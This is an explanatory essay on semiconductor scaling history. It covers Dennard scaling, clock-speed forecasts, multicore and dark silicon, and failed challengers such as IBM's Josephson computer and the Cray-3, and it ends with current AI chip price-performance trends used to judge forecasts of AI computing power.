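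Defenders of the trend can point to A14, whose smaller memory cell contradicts the 2022 claims that memory cells had stopped shrinking. They can also cite stacked transistors, which add density without finer lines. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* reports that TSMC has demonstrated stacked memory cells about 30 percent smaller than comparable flat ones. Buyers of AI chips also care less about cost than phone makers do, so they may pay for generations that would otherwise not be worth developing.

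Manufacturers are meanwhile putting more silicon into each package. TSMC now produces packages 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. For 2028 it plans packages 14 times that printable area, enough for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. This revives the first cause in Moore's table, larger chips, but because the buyer pays for all the extra silicon, it raises computing power per package much more than computing power per dollar.

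These replies are good evidence that density will keep improving, but not that it will return to the old rate. At 1.2 times every three years, density would rise about 2.5-fold in fifteen years, compared with about 180-fold if it doubled every two years. If stacking also made everything on the chip 30 percent smaller, the gain would be about 3.6-fold. A forecaster who expects a much larger improvement in price-performance by the early 2040s needs a reason other than smaller transistors.

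## Checking what holds a trend up: the end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and cut the power it used. Forecasters therefore expected clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, to keep rising along with transistor density. Density kept growing for many years afterwards, but clock speed almost stopped rising. The two trends depended on different conditions, and the engineers who first worked out the conditions for higher speed had already identified the one that would fail.

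### The 1974 rule

If engineers only shorten a transistor's channel, the voltage at one end starts to interfere with the gate's control over the current. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by shrinking the dimensions and voltages in proportion. They took a typical commercial transistor with a 5-micron channel, divided its length, width, insulator thickness and voltages by 5, and made the impurities five times as concentrated. The voltage across each micron then stays the same, so electrons move as fast as before.

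If the shrinking factor is k, the consequences follow in a few steps.

1. Length and width each fall by k, so a transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area.
2. A thinner insulator makes the gate k times as effective, but the current also depends on the square of the voltage. The current therefore changes by k ÷ k², or 1/k.
3. Capacitance, the charge that the gate stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. It also falls by k.
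4. The switching delay is the stored charge divided by the current, or C × V ÷ I. This is (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k), so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times as fast.
5. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/k² of its old power.
6. Power and area have both fallen by k², so the power per unit of area stays the same.

The standard formula for the power of a switching circuit gives the same result:

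power = a × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock speed and a is the fraction of clock ticks on which the circuit switches. C × V² is the energy lost as heat when the circuit charges and discharges, half in each step, according to lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame. Under Dennard's rule, C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k² and f rises by k, so power again falls by k².

Dennard and his colleagues built transistors with k = 5. The measured current curves of the large and small devices nearly coincided after rescaling. They attributed the closeness of the match to luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely. More accurate measurements on larger devices showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily in silicon with the higher concentration of impurities. They also warned that wires would not speed up with the transistors, because a thinner wire has more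 resistance and a signal takes as long as before to cross it.

Each chip generation usually shrank transistor dimensions by a factor k of about 1.4, so twice as many transistors fitted into the same area and ran 1.4 times as fast for the same total power. Transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling failed, because manufacturers could add transistors that switched less often. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), the growth could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted, but this applies to chips that switch most of their transistors at full speed.

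### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and it falls about tenfold for every 60 millivolts by which the gate sits below the threshold. This is the best case at room temperature. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore makes a transistor that is switched off leak about ten times as much, and lowering it by 100 millivolts gives

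10^(100 ÷ 60) ≈ 46 times as much.

Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that shrinking the transistor does not change the 60 millivolts, which depends on temperature. In principle, a designer could also divide the absolute temperature by k, but that would change how easily electrons move and upset the rest of the rule. They concluded that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept leakage that did not scale. They were mainly worried about memory chips, which lose their data when charge leaks away.

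Leakage did little harm for decades because threshold voltages were high. At a threshold of 2 volts, as in the commercial transistor of 1974, leakage is some 33 factors of ten below the current at the threshold, so even a billionfold increase would have gone unnoticed. At 0.4 volts it is fewer than seven factors of ten below, and at 0.2 volts about three. By the time thresholds were that low, a chip also had tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, all leaking at once.

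Designers could have kept the threshold fixed and lowered only the supply voltage, but a transistor's current depends on the gap between the two. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 volts and the supply voltage is divided by 1.4, from 1.2 volts to 0.86. The gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.56 volts. By the same formulas as above, the transistor becomes only about 5 percent faster, compared with 40 percent under Dennard's rule.

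The insulator was another obstacle, because by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick and current had started to pass through it. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, blame both problems and date the end of Dennard scaling to the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004. They add that the original theory considered neither problem, but the 1974 paper did discuss leakage as a threat to memory, though not as a large part of a chip's power.

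The table shows what one generation with k = 1.4 does to the heat a chip gives off once the voltage is stuck.

| Case | Power per transistor | Transistors per area | Power per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rule: voltage ÷ 1.4, clock × 1.4 | × 0.5 | × 2 | × 1 |
| Voltage fixed, clock unchanged | × 0.7 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Voltage fixed, clock × 1.4 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |

In practice the voltage kept falling, but slowly. Hardavellas (2012) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* that transistor counts grew tenfold over a decade while the supply voltage fell by only 30 percent. A tenfold rise in density means dividing lengths by about 3.2, so Dennard's rule would have cut the voltage by 68 percent.

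### What people forecast for clock speed

Much of the growth in processor performance came from faster clock speeds. Hennessy (2019), a Stanford computer scientist, attributes about 1,300-fold of a roughly million-fold gain over four decades to clock speed, which rose from 3 MHz to 4 GHz.

Intel's early forecasts of processor speed were too low. In 1989 the company expected 150 MHz in 1996 and 250 MHz in 2000, but actual speeds were 200 MHz and 1.5 GHz. In *The Future of Microprocessors*, Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor products, described the 1996 miss and raised the forecast to 900 MHz for 2000 and 4 GHz for 2006. In a speech that November, Intel's chief executive, Grove (1996, *Keynote Transcript*), forecast 10 GHz for 2011 based on "past performance, existing technology and the laws of physics". That meant doubling from 200 MHz every 2.7 years, which was slower than the recent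 trend and probably seemed prudent.

Others in the industry had similar expectations. The American chip industry's roadmap, which Nair (2002) of IBM reproduces, projected clock speeds of 3.5 GHz for high-performance chips in 2005, 6 GHz in 2008 and 10 GHz in 2011. Chulalongkorn University's *Future Architecture of microprocessors* summarises a more cautious forecast of 2 GHz for 2010, from a 1997 issue of *IEEE Computer*.

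In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, the Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger (2001) calculated what would happen if transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage barely fell. Chips would need too much power for any practical use, so he wrote that "business as usual" would not work. Yet he closed by predicting 20 to 30 GHz for 2010, which was close to the trend he had just shown to be unworkable. Intel's fastest chip at the time ran at 1.5 GHz, and doubling that every two years until 2010 gives 34 GHz. He recalled that Intel's 1989 forecast had been far too low, which may have made him reluctant to be cautious again.

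| Forecast | Year forecast | Forecast, GHz | Fastest Intel PC processors, GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (1989) | 2000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Yu | 2000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Industry roadmap | 2005 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Yu | 2006 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Industry roadmap | 2008 | 6 | 3.3 |
| *IEEE Computer* (1997) | 2010 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Gelsinger | 2010 | 20–30 | 3.6 |
| Grove and the industry roadmap | 2011 | 10 | 3.5 |

Clock-speed forecasts for years up to 2006 were too low or about right, and most for later years were several times too high. Yu's forecast of 4 GHz was close, but it depended on supply voltages falling well below 1 volt by 2006, which he wrote would take breakthroughs. Supplies were still above 1 volt that year, and the 3.8 GHz chip dated from 2004. A forecaster who had followed voltage as well as clock speed could have seen the trouble several years early.

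Engineers at Intel saw the end of Dennard scaling coming. *MOS Scaling* (1998), published in Intel's own journal, warned that the previous decade's trends would be "extremely difficult if not impossible to maintain" without new methods. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* describes a similar warning by the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar in *IEEE Micro* in 1999. Borkar wrote about the problem again in 2003, in ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips*, when leakage was approaching half of a chip's total power. Beyond that point, lowering the voltage further doesn't help, because the extra leakage cancels the power saved. These warnings gave the right cause and roughly the right date, so they deserve more credit than the forecasts in the table.

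### Intel changes course

Designers had made the heat problem worse by raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. Gelsinger wrote that clock speeds rose 50-fold over the 1990s, while the finest lines shrank from 1 micron to 0.18 micron. The rule would have given a 5.6-fold rise. He credited better manufacturing with about a 13-fold increase and better design with a 4-fold increase. Manufacturers had lowered the voltage by less than the rule required, which made transistors faster but hotter. Designers had also split each instruction into more, shorter steps so the clock could tick faster. Because such a chip does less work per tick, it gains little unless the clock speed rises.

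The Pentium 4 took this approach furthest. Its 90-nanometre version, released in February 2004, passed instructions through 31 steps and used more power than its predecessor at the same clock speed. That May, Intel cancelled the next design, Tejas, along with its server version. In October it dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4, and in the spring of 2005 it began selling desktop chips with two processors, or cores. The Core 2 of 2006 had about 14 steps and a slower clock, but it outperformed the Pentium 4. Slides for a 2005 Hot Chips keynote, *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, reported that each manufacturing generation still cut power, but by less than before, and that leakage had become significant.

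Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. If a designer lowers the clock speed by 20 percent, the voltage can also fall by roughly 20 percent, unless it is already near its minimum. Each core then uses 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of the original power, so two of them use about as much power as the original and do up to 1.6 times as much work. Gelsinger had made a related argument in 2001, that doubling the area of a single processor typically made it only 1.4 times as fast, whereas two processors in the same area could handle business transactions nearly twice as fast.

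Computers with several processors date from the 1960s, and *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) attributes their move onto a single chip to trends in manufacturing. Intel's 1989 forecast included several processors on one chip by 2000. By 1996 Yu considered that part wrong, because designers had found ways to run more instructions at once inside a single processor. The prediction came true about five years late.

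Because of the change of course, part of Grove's forecast still came true. Besides 10 GHz, he had predicted a billion transistors and 100,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) for 2011, up from 400 MIPS in 1996. This 250-fold gain would have come from a clock 50 times faster and five times as much work per tick. Intel's Core i7-2600K of 2011 had about a billion transistors and reached roughly 117,000 MIPS at 3.4 GHz. That was about 290 times the 1996 figure, with a clock 17 times faster and 17 times as much work per tick. The chip's four cores accounted for a factor of four in the work per tick.

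Grove's total was therefore right, although the largest part of his calculation was wrong by a factor of three. But buyers got the full gain only if their software could divide its work among four cores. A program that used only one core ran about 73 times as fast as in 1996, so for its users the forecast was more than three times too high.

### A forecast for multicore chips

After 2005 many researchers expected the number of cores to double with each generation and performance to double with it. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* by asking whether performance would double five times between 2008 and 2024, making processors 32 times as fast.

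"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" collected data on 152 processors and used the best 45-nanometre designs to estimate how much area and power a core needs for a given speed. It then scaled these estimates through five more generations, down to 8 nanometres, once using the industry's 2010 roadmap and once using more cautious figures from Borkar. For each generation, it searched for the best arrangement of cores for 12 parallel programs. The cores were limited to 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the same as in a four-core chip of 2008.

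Projected performance rose 7.9-fold by 2024 with the roadmap's figures and 3.5-fold by 2018 with Borkar's. For chips organised like GPUs, with many small cores, the gains were only 2.7-fold and 2.4-fold, respectively. Power was the main limit on these gains. By the 8-nanometre generation, more than half of the chip's area would have to stay switched off, a problem known as dark silicon.

The programs themselves also limited the gain. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on N cores, the speed-up is

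1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.95 and 32 cores, this gives a speedup of 12.5, because the remaining 5 percent still runs on one core. In the 12 programs, p ranged from 0.75 to 0.9999.

The roadmap's projections for clock speed were still too high. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated that, under the roadmap, an existing 3.06 GHz core would reach 11.78 GHz by 2024. They also noted a consensus that the power savings the roadmap assumed were unlikely. The fastest PC processors of 2024 peaked at about 6 GHz, and only for short periods.

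The forecast of fewer than 64 cores in a typical best design for 125 watts was close. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) describes server processors with up to 288 small cores that draw 500 watts, or about 1.7 watts per core. At that rate, 125 watts would supply 72 cores. The real chips have four times as many because manufacturers let power rise to 500 watts. They also avoided leaving half of each chip dark by using simpler cores and circuits that shut down when idle. Google's AI chips, for example, can switch off unused units from one clock cycle to the next.

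The forecast for GPUs was much too low for AI. A leading NVIDIA accelerator of 2010 performed about 10^12 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and drew about 240 watts. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on 700 watts, roughly 20 times as much per watt. The 12 test programs spend much of their time waiting for memory or running on few cores, whereas the matrix multiplication used in AI splits almost perfectly into parallel work. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues also said their model left out specialised arithmetic units, which later became central to AI chips. Their forecast was sound for the programs they tested, but a reader in 2011 could easily have applied it too widely.

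### Energy efficiency slows down

Dennard scaling had also driven the fall in energy per operation. In *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009) combined Nordhaus's measure of computing power with measured electricity use at full load. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years since ENIAC in 1946. For PCs alone, the doubling time from 1981 to 2009 was 1.49 years.

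"Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing" gave every reason to expect the trend to continue for at least five to ten more years. This was partly because the physicist Richard Feynman had estimated in 1985 that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10^11, and it had improved by only about 4 × 10^4 since then. But a distant physical limit doesn't tell us how fast efficiency will improve. The supply voltage had already almost stopped falling, and a change in the last five years barely affects a line fitted through six decades of data.

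Koomey later found that efficiency at full load had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000. Supercomputers improved at a similar pace. The fastest machine of late 2008, Roadrunner, delivered about 0.45 billion FLOP/s per watt, and Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki give 63 billion for Europe's JUPITER in November 2025. That is a 140-fold gain in 17 years, or a doubling every 2.4 years. At the old rate of one doubling every 1.57 years, the gain would have been about 1,800-fold. Over the ten years that Koomey and colleagues had in mind, the old rate gives an 83-fold gain and a doubling every 2.6 years gives 14-fold.

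Some researchers expect the slowdown to get worse. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, put the energy floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation. Their figures for NVIDIA's H100 imply about 180 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, which is too low because NVIDIA's headline speed counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Operations on 4-bit numbers need less energy than 8-bit ones. The floor therefore depends on the number format, and a forecaster should treat it as a limit of present designs.

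Computing power per chip kept growing after 2004, although clock speed, once its largest driver, had nearly stopped rising. More cores, specialised circuits, shorter number formats and more electricity made up much of the difference. Katti and colleagues put the chips of the 1980s at a few watts. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki list an NVIDIA accelerator of 2025, the B300, at 1,400 watts, twice the power of the H100 three years earlier. If power per package kept doubling every three years, it would reach about 45 kilowatts in fifteen years. Forecasters who extend the recent growth in speed per chip therefore need to estimate how much power buyers will be able to supply and how much heat they will be able to remove.

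## Judging a replacement: attempts to supplant the incumbent chip

Now that silicon chips improve more slowly, inventors who propose analog, optical or brain-inspired machines for AI have an easier case to make. Engineers have tried to replace the incumbent chip before, usually because a laboratory device was many times faster. A forecaster has to estimate how much of that speed advantage will remain when the new machine goes on sale.

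### How long a lead lasts

Suppose that a challenger's prototype has ten times the price-performance of today's chips and stays the same while its makers prepare it for production. If the incumbent improves by a fraction g each year, the lead disappears after

years = ln(lead) ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 37 percent a year, a plausible rate for AI chips, a tenfold gain takes 2.303 ÷ 0.315, or 7.3 years. At 49 percent it takes 5.8 years.

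| Challenger's lead | Incumbent improves 15% a year | 37% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.9 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 16.5 years | 7.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 40 times | 26 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| 100 times | 33 years | 15 years | 12 years |

Buyers lose interest well before the lead disappears. During five years of development, a tenfold lead shrinks to 2.1 times if the incumbent improves 37 percent a year, or to 1.4 times at 49 percent. Leads that small may not repay the cost of rewriting software. If the challenger also improves, by a fraction h a year, the divisor becomes ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h), so a challenger that improves as fast as the incumbent keeps its lead.

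### IBM's superconducting computer

Some metals become superconductors near absolute zero, losing all electrical resistance. In 1962 the physicist Brian Josephson predicted that current could cross a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors without any voltage. When the current exceeds a critical value, the voltage across this junction jumps to about 3 millivolts, and the states with and without voltage can represent 0 and 1. The jump is fast and uses very little power because such a low voltage stores little charge.

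IBM worked on an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron, for about nine years before giving up in 1965. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) describes the Josephson programme that followed. By the late 1970s, the programme's logic circuits switched in as little as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), comparable to silicon CMOS chips of about 2004.

According to Mody's *Between research and development* (2016), the programme peaked in the early 1980s at about 125 people and $20 million a year. The US National Security Agency, which wanted a faster codebreaking machine, paid about a quarter of the cost. Mody puts the total cost over nearly 20 years at roughly $250 million in today's dollars.

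Resetting the switches was one of three problems that kept IBM from turning them into a fast computer. A junction that has switched on stays on until its supply current falls almost to zero, so IBM reversed the current at the end of every clock cycle. If the current reversed too quickly, a junction occasionally failed to reset, a fault called punchthrough. Reversing the current more slowly made the fault rarer but did not eliminate it. Gallagher and colleagues judged that a large system might work with a 2-nanosecond cycle but probably not with a 1-nanosecond cycle. Even 1 nanosecond is 77 times as long as the 13-picosecond switching time.

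Heat could also switch a junction on by accident. To prevent this, designers had to keep the critical current above about 100 microamps, even at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Neither current nor voltage could fall as Dennard's rule requires, so packing twice as many junctions into an area would roughly double the heat produced there.

The programme also never produced a reliable design for the fast memory chip that the computer needed. When IBM tested the main signal path of its planned prototype, the path worked with a 3.7-nanosecond cycle, but IBM had used a wire that delayed signals by one nanosecond in place of the missing memory.

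In 1980 the IBM physicist Emerson Pugh led a team that compared Josephson technology with bipolar silicon, the fast type of transistor then used in mainframes. Looking 15 years ahead, the team estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the programme, but the director of research gave a new manager, Joseph Logue, two years to make the technology work. By 1983 the expected lead was about threefold at launch and likely to shrink. IBM ended the programme that September.

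The decision was sound. *The History of the Mainframe*, by the retired IBM engineers Guadagno, Nasser and Price, lists the speed of the company's largest mainframe as 24 MIPS in 1982 and 124 in 1989. That is growth of 26 percent a year, partly from adding processors, and at that rate a threefold lead lasts less than five years. A 1982 magazine article that Mody quotes anticipated a refrigerated machine that would run at 60 MIPS, a speed IBM's ordinary mainframes passed in 1987.

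Japan's government continued to fund Josephson research until 1989, and the results give some idea of what IBM would have achieved if it had continued too. Fujitsu demonstrated a working 4-kilobit Josephson memory in 1988, but by then IBM had a slightly larger silicon memory that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature.

### What a computer device must do

In 1985 the IBM physicist Robert Keyes published a list of what makes a good computer device, which Spencer (1986) summarises in *computer devices*. Manufacturers must be able to make thousands of the devices on a chip, and circuits must work even though mass-produced devices vary. Each device must restore a weakened signal to a clean 0 or 1 because, as Keyes later wrote in *Physics Today* (1992), a signal may pass through hundreds or thousands of devices. Restoring signals reliably takes high gain, meaning that a small change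 at the input produces a large change at the output.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a device's output is

0.5 + gain × (input − switching point)

and can never go below 0 or above 1. With a gain of 1.2 and a switching point of 0.5, an input of 0.9 comes out as 0.98, closer to a clean 1. If a manufacturing variation moves the switching point to 0.6, the output is 0.86. After seven such devices in a row the signal falls below 0.5, and the 1 has turned into a 0. With a gain of 10, the same imperfect device produces a full 1.

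Devices must also be easy to connect. One output should be able to drive several inputs, a device should accept several inputs, and the output should not disturb the input. Keyes also wanted devices that switch in both directions without a separate reset, and that can turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

| Requirement | Silicon transistor | Gallium arsenide transistor | Josephson junction |
|---|---|---|---|
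| High gain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerates variation | Yes | Only with tight control of a critical layer | Poorly |
| Switches both ways unaided | Yes | Yes | No, in IBM's design |
| Easy to mass-produce | Yes | Harder | Harder |

Keyes wrote the list after IBM had cancelled its programme, so hindsight probably helped. In 1975 he had called superconducting devices the most likely candidate for much larger and faster computers. He admitted in 1985 that such limits are hard to see in advance and that engineers discover them "by expensive experience".

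People at IBM also disagreed about how much variation mattered. Keyes's *Component variability as a limit in digital electronics* (2008) blames the failure of Josephson junctions and other rivals on differences between supposedly identical parts. Gallagher and colleagues write that IBM's production line met most of its targets by mid-1983, with critical currents that varied by 10 to 15 percent across a chip, and that manufacturing was not the limiting factor. Both may be partly right, because the unsolved memory design had very little room for error. Keyes's list is still useful to forecasters, since the inventors of a device with low gain or no way to restore signals need to explain convincingly how it will work despite that.

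### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Gallium arsenide can also form transistors, and electrons accelerate more easily in it than in silicon. It meets most of Keyes's requirements, but Spencer's summary lists several practical difficulties. Silicon grows a tough insulating layer when it oxidises, and gallium arsenide has no equivalent. The voltage at which a gallium arsenide transistor turns on is sensitive to the thickness and composition of one layer. The speed advantage also shrinks in smaller transistors, where strong electric fields drive electrons to their maximum speed. Keyes expected the material to keep a niche in radio amplifiers and doubted that it would compete with silicon in general, and both predictions proved correct.

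Seymour Cray, who designed most of the fastest computers of the 1960s and 1970s, chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3. According to the Computer History Museum's *Smaller and Faster*, he wanted ten times the speed of the Cray-2 of 1985 and did not want to follow the trend towards many slower processors. In 1989 his company, Cray Research, decided the project was too risky and moved it into a new firm, Cray Computer, with a $100 million investment.

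The first customer, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, cancelled its $30 million order in December 1991 after Cray Computer missed a deadline for tests. It bought a silicon C-90 from Cray Research at a comparable price instead. By then the project had cost more than $200 million since 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Cancels Supercomputer in Blow to Cray*. Cray Computer later spent most of its remaining $65 million in cash, so the total was probably above $250 million.

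The Cray-3 did work. NCAR's *CCC Cray-3*, a page by the American atmospheric research centre that borrowed one in 1993, gives its clock speed as 480 MHz, the fastest of any supercomputer then available. Nobody bought one, and its maker went bankrupt in March 1995.

Silicon had caught up during development. Peak speed rose from 1.9 billion FLOP/s on the Cray-2 in 1985 to 16 billion on the C-90 in 1991, a more than eightfold increase, or about 43 percent a year. Much of the gain came from using 16 processors instead of four, the approach Cray had rejected. His target of ten times the Cray-2's speed was ambitious in 1985, but a machine that met it in 1991 would have been only slightly faster than the C-90.

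The small market also raised the cost of each machine. Smith (1995), in *Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11*, explains that Cray had to acquire his own gallium arsenide factory and could spread its costs over only a dozen or so machines. Sharing $200 million among 12 machines adds about $17 million to the cost of each, more than half of what Livermore had agreed to pay. Cray's competitors bought microprocessors and other parts that manufacturers already made in volume for workstations. The computer designer Gordon Bell told the Los Angeles Times that a company that departs from common practice has to make and pay for every invention itself.

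### How slower chips took over the mainframe

IBM's mainframes used bipolar transistors until the early 1990s. These transistors were the fastest available, but they drew a lot of current and needed water cooling. CMOS circuits pair two types of transistor so that one blocks the current whenever the circuit is not switching, which saves a great deal of power.

IBM announced its last bipolar mainframe in 1993 and its first CMOS one a year later. Guadagno and colleagues list the fastest machine each year.

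| Year | Technology | Speed, MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Bipolar | 405 |
| 1994 | CMOS | 66 |
| 1995 | CMOS | 186 |
| 1996 | CMOS | 413 |
| 1997 | CMOS | 505 |
| 1998 | CMOS | 1,148 |

IBM switched from bipolar chips to CMOS, which was six times slower, because it expected CMOS to improve faster. Bipolar performance was doubling only about every four years, compared with every 18 months for CMOS, and IBM could not afford the next bipolar factory. From the CMOS rate, a forecaster in 1994 could have calculated that CMOS would take about 3.9 years to match the last bipolar machine, reaching it in early 1998. Slegel and Averill (1999), who worked on the new processors, date the match to 1997.

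How CMOS compared with bipolar chips in 1994 also depended on what was measured. In a ten-processor mainframe, 30 CMOS chips replaced 5,960 bipolar ones, and power use fell from 144 kilovolt-amperes to 5. A buyer who was short of electricity or floor space had a reason to switch years before CMOS matched bipolar chips in speed.

Customers with the heaviest workloads did not want to wait for CMOS to catch up. Hitachi kept improving its bipolar technology and sold machines three to four times as fast as single-chip CMOS machines, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shift of mainframe CPUs to CMOS*. The trade journalist Morgan reports that Hitachi won about half of the capacity bought by the largest mainframe users, compared with its traditional share of 5 to 10 percent. Hitachi's advantage lasted three or four years, and after 2000 it used CMOS chips from IBM. IBM was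 right about the technology but lost sales by moving to CMOS early.

CMOS improved quickly, largely because makers of personal computers bought so many CMOS chips. *Teardown of a logic chip from a vintage IBM ES/9000 mainframe* (2021) compares a $1.5 million bipolar mainframe with a $10,000 personal computer of the same period. The mainframe was about twice as fast, so the personal computer offered about 75 times as much speed per dollar. This comparison leaves out the mainframe's much faster data movement, but such a large gap was hard for a low-volume technology to overcome.

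### Gaming cards and neural networks

GPUs calculate the colours of many pixels at once, so they have many simple cores where an ordinary processor (CPU) has a few complex ones. This design also suits the matrix multiplications in neural networks, the models behind modern AI. Gamers had already paid for GPU development when researchers began using the chips for AI.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on a gaming card with 240 cores. Training ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU, with the largest gains on the largest networks. A network with 45 million parameters took about 29 minutes to process a million examples, compared with more than a day on the CPU. The gain depended on careful programming. When the card multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in 20 milliseconds, arithmetic took up only 0.5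 percent of that time and moving data in and out took up the rest, so Raina and colleagues kept the whole network in the card's own memory.

A year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card to train a plain network with a decades-old method. The network misread 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits, beating the previous record of 39. Training took 114 hours, and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed. They also credit NVIDIA's CUDA programming language, released in 2007. Before then, programmers had to write their calculations as graphics operations.

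In 2012 a network trained for under a week on two gaming GPUs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and GPUs soon became the standard hardware for training neural networks. The CPU remained the incumbent for most other work, so the GPU replaced it for one kind of task.

CMOS and GPUs both came from existing mass markets, as vacuum tubes had come from radio. Superconducting logic had no mass market, and gallium arsenide's market was for radio parts, not the dense logic chips Cray needed. Four cases cannot prove a rule, and because both successes were silicon chips that existing factories could make, they are weak evidence about a challenger that needs new materials or a different way of representing numbers.

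### Did the incumbent win on merit?

Software, factories and training all suit the incumbent, so a challenger may lose even if it would be better with the same support. Hooker (2020) makes a related argument in *The Hardware Lottery*, saying that a research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

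Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs handled large matrix multiplications badly, and the field did not widely accept deep networks until about three decades after the basic methods appeared. Companies and laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, including an analog one, but without a consumer market they could not pay for repeated redesigns. She also points out that ordinary processors improved so fast that they quickly overtook specialised ones.

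The effect may now favour GPUs. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on accelerators, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also warns that hardware built for transformers, the design behind most language models, could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion.

Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, but some evidence can help in a particular case. If an obstacle would remain even with perfect software and unlimited money for factories, the hardware lottery is a poor explanation for the failure. Punchthrough and thermal noise in IBM's junctions were such obstacles. If the main obstacle is the price of small production runs, as it partly was for Cray, the lottery is a more plausible explanation. A fair test of capsule networks would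 run them and their rivals on hardware designed for each and compare accuracy at equal cost.

Neural networks come closest to a natural experiment, because Cireşan and colleagues kept an old training method and changed the hardware. They estimated that computing power per euro grows 100-fold to 1,000-fold a decade, so ordinary progress would have matched their 40-fold speedup in roughly five to eight years. The poor fit between neural networks and CPUs therefore probably explains less than a decade of the delay, and a general shortage of computing power explains much of the rest. This estimate may understate the effect of the poor fit, because slow hardware also discourages people from working on an idea at all.

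A forecaster predicting which chip buyers will use should count the incumbent's software and factories as a real advantage, even if the challenger would have won with equal support. But an advantage that comes from suiting the current work can disappear when the work changes, as the CPU's did. If AI developers began to widely use models that run poorly on GPUs, a forecaster would have good reason to raise the estimated chance of a replacement.

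## Applying the record to current forecasts of AI computing power

A challenger has to beat the silicon chips on sale when it arrives, so a forecaster needs to estimate how fast silicon chips will improve. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks the main trends. As in the historical cases, the estimated rate depends on the measure, the period and what has driven the gains.

### The latest figures

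Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip's rating is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same number for NVIDIA's H100. Google's TPU v7 has a rating of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

| Quantity | Latest estimate | Period | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times a year | since 2020 | 4 to 6 times |
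| Price-performance of accelerators sold | 49% a year | 2023–25 | 36% to 66% |
| Energy efficiency of leading accelerators | about 30–40% a year | recent generations | none given |
| Computing power of accelerators sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | since 2024 | none given |
| Total computing power of accelerators sold | over 15 million H100-equivalents | to the end of 2025 | none given |

The growth in training compute comes mostly from spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5 times a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 3.5 gives growth of about 1.4 times a year in compute per dollar, close to the separate estimate of 49 percent.

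Longer training runs have also increased training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated that training compute grew 4.8 times a year, while the compute available for a run of fixed length grew only 3.2 times a year. Longer runs therefore supplied a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a three-month run would grow to a full year in about three and a half years.

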